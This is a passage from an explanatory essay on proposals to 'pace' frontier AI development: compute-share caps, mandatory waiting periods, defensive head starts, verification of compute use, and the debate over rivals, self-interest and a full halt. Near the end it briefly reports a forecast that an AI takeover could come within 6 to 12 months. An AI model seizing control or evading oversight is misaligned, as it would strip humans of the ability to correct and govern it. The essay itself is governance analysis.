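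In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose instead limiting the share of computing power that goes into capability research. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to this research and 19 percent to customers, then moves most of the research share to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on that share from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year.

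All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The project also advocates the cap, which does best in the estimates. But the ranking is plausible, because a cap removes resources from research every day, while a wait removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one.

Delay also does not fully measure what Anthropic did. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it is delayed by only days.

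### Defending before a capability spreads

A developer can also gain time after a capability first appears by giving it to defenders before attackers can get it elsewhere. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the unreleased model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software, as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

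The interval before a less careful developer catches up is short. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks of Mythos Preview. In that time, defenders must find flaws, write fixes and get every user to install them. This is easiest inside a single organisation. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding.

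Pacing gives defenders more time before followers catch up to the leader's current capabilities only if the followers slow down too. Suppose a follower is 24 points behind and both companies advance by 4 points a month. Defenders then have six months before the follower reaches the leader's current level. If both companies slow to 2 points a month, defenders have a year. If only the leader slows, defenders still have six months to prepare for today's capabilities, but the gap closes after a year, and they then get no head start on new ones.

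### The threshold comes back

Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone must decide how much greater is significant. Suppose the threshold is a 20 percent improvement over the previous model. A company could release ten models, each 5 percent better than the last, and never have to wait, even though the tenth would be 63 percent better than the model the company started with.

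A different comparison can close that gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, which would cover the fourth 5 percent improvement. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The post also mentions an AI Futures Project idea to allow only models trained at least nine months ago to assist with AI research. Officials would then need only a model's training date instead of a comparison of capabilities, though they would have to decide when further training turns an old model into a new one.

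These lines are easier to draw than a capability threshold, because officials only have to compare one model with another and don't need to know where danger begins. A mistake also does less harm. If officials wrongly decide that a model is much stronger, the company can't use it for capability research for two or three months, but the waiting period itself doesn't stop the company from selling it.

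Other proposals described as pacing are ordinary thresholds. Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching gains in safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not go beyond a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but they also think companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text less well.

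Inspectors must also be able to check that a company is obeying the rule. A company could say it is waiting while secretly running the new model on unmonitored chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore argues that nearly every form of pacing requires companies to report how they use their computing power and auditors to check the reports.

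### Rivals that keep going

A company that waits alone may be overtaken, and this concern led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's remark that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait on its own, but wants the law to impose the longer one on everyone.

A US law would not cover China. If a 60-day wait delays American companies by about four months while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the US could lose between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

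Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the work, computing power substitutes for researchers, so the country with more of it can run more experiments and regain lost time. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Both replies make a delay of a few months look manageable, but they are less convincing for a slowdown of many years.

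### Who should set the pace

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX supported Amodei's September proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Others suspected self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

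In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when he made them. Karpf also doubts that companies will restrain themselves without government enforcement. He expects evaluators inside a company to be captured by it or outmatched unless they have legal backing.

The charge of self-interest applies only partly to a waiting period. If every company waits equally long, the leader is likely to stay ahead, but it also gives up the most because it has the best model to use. Karpf's objection about enforcement applies more clearly to Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company can shorten or abandon, than to a wait required by law whose length an agency controls.

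### Those who want a halt

People who expect catastrophe consider a modest slowdown inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop the car. Even if the point of no return were six model generations away and no progress happened during the waits, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. He also rejects making the longer wait depend on competitors, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

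Others reach a similar conclusion from forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would favor resuming research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

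Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. It could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and it would postpone large benefits in fields such as medicine. He also believes careful developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

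Lifland nevertheless supports the waiting period and sees the 14-day version as useful practice. A company that has kept its newest model out of research for two weeks has already decided which uses to block and how to check compliance. An agency could then lengthen the wait without designing a new rule, although each extension would burden the companies more and give them a stronger reason to resist.
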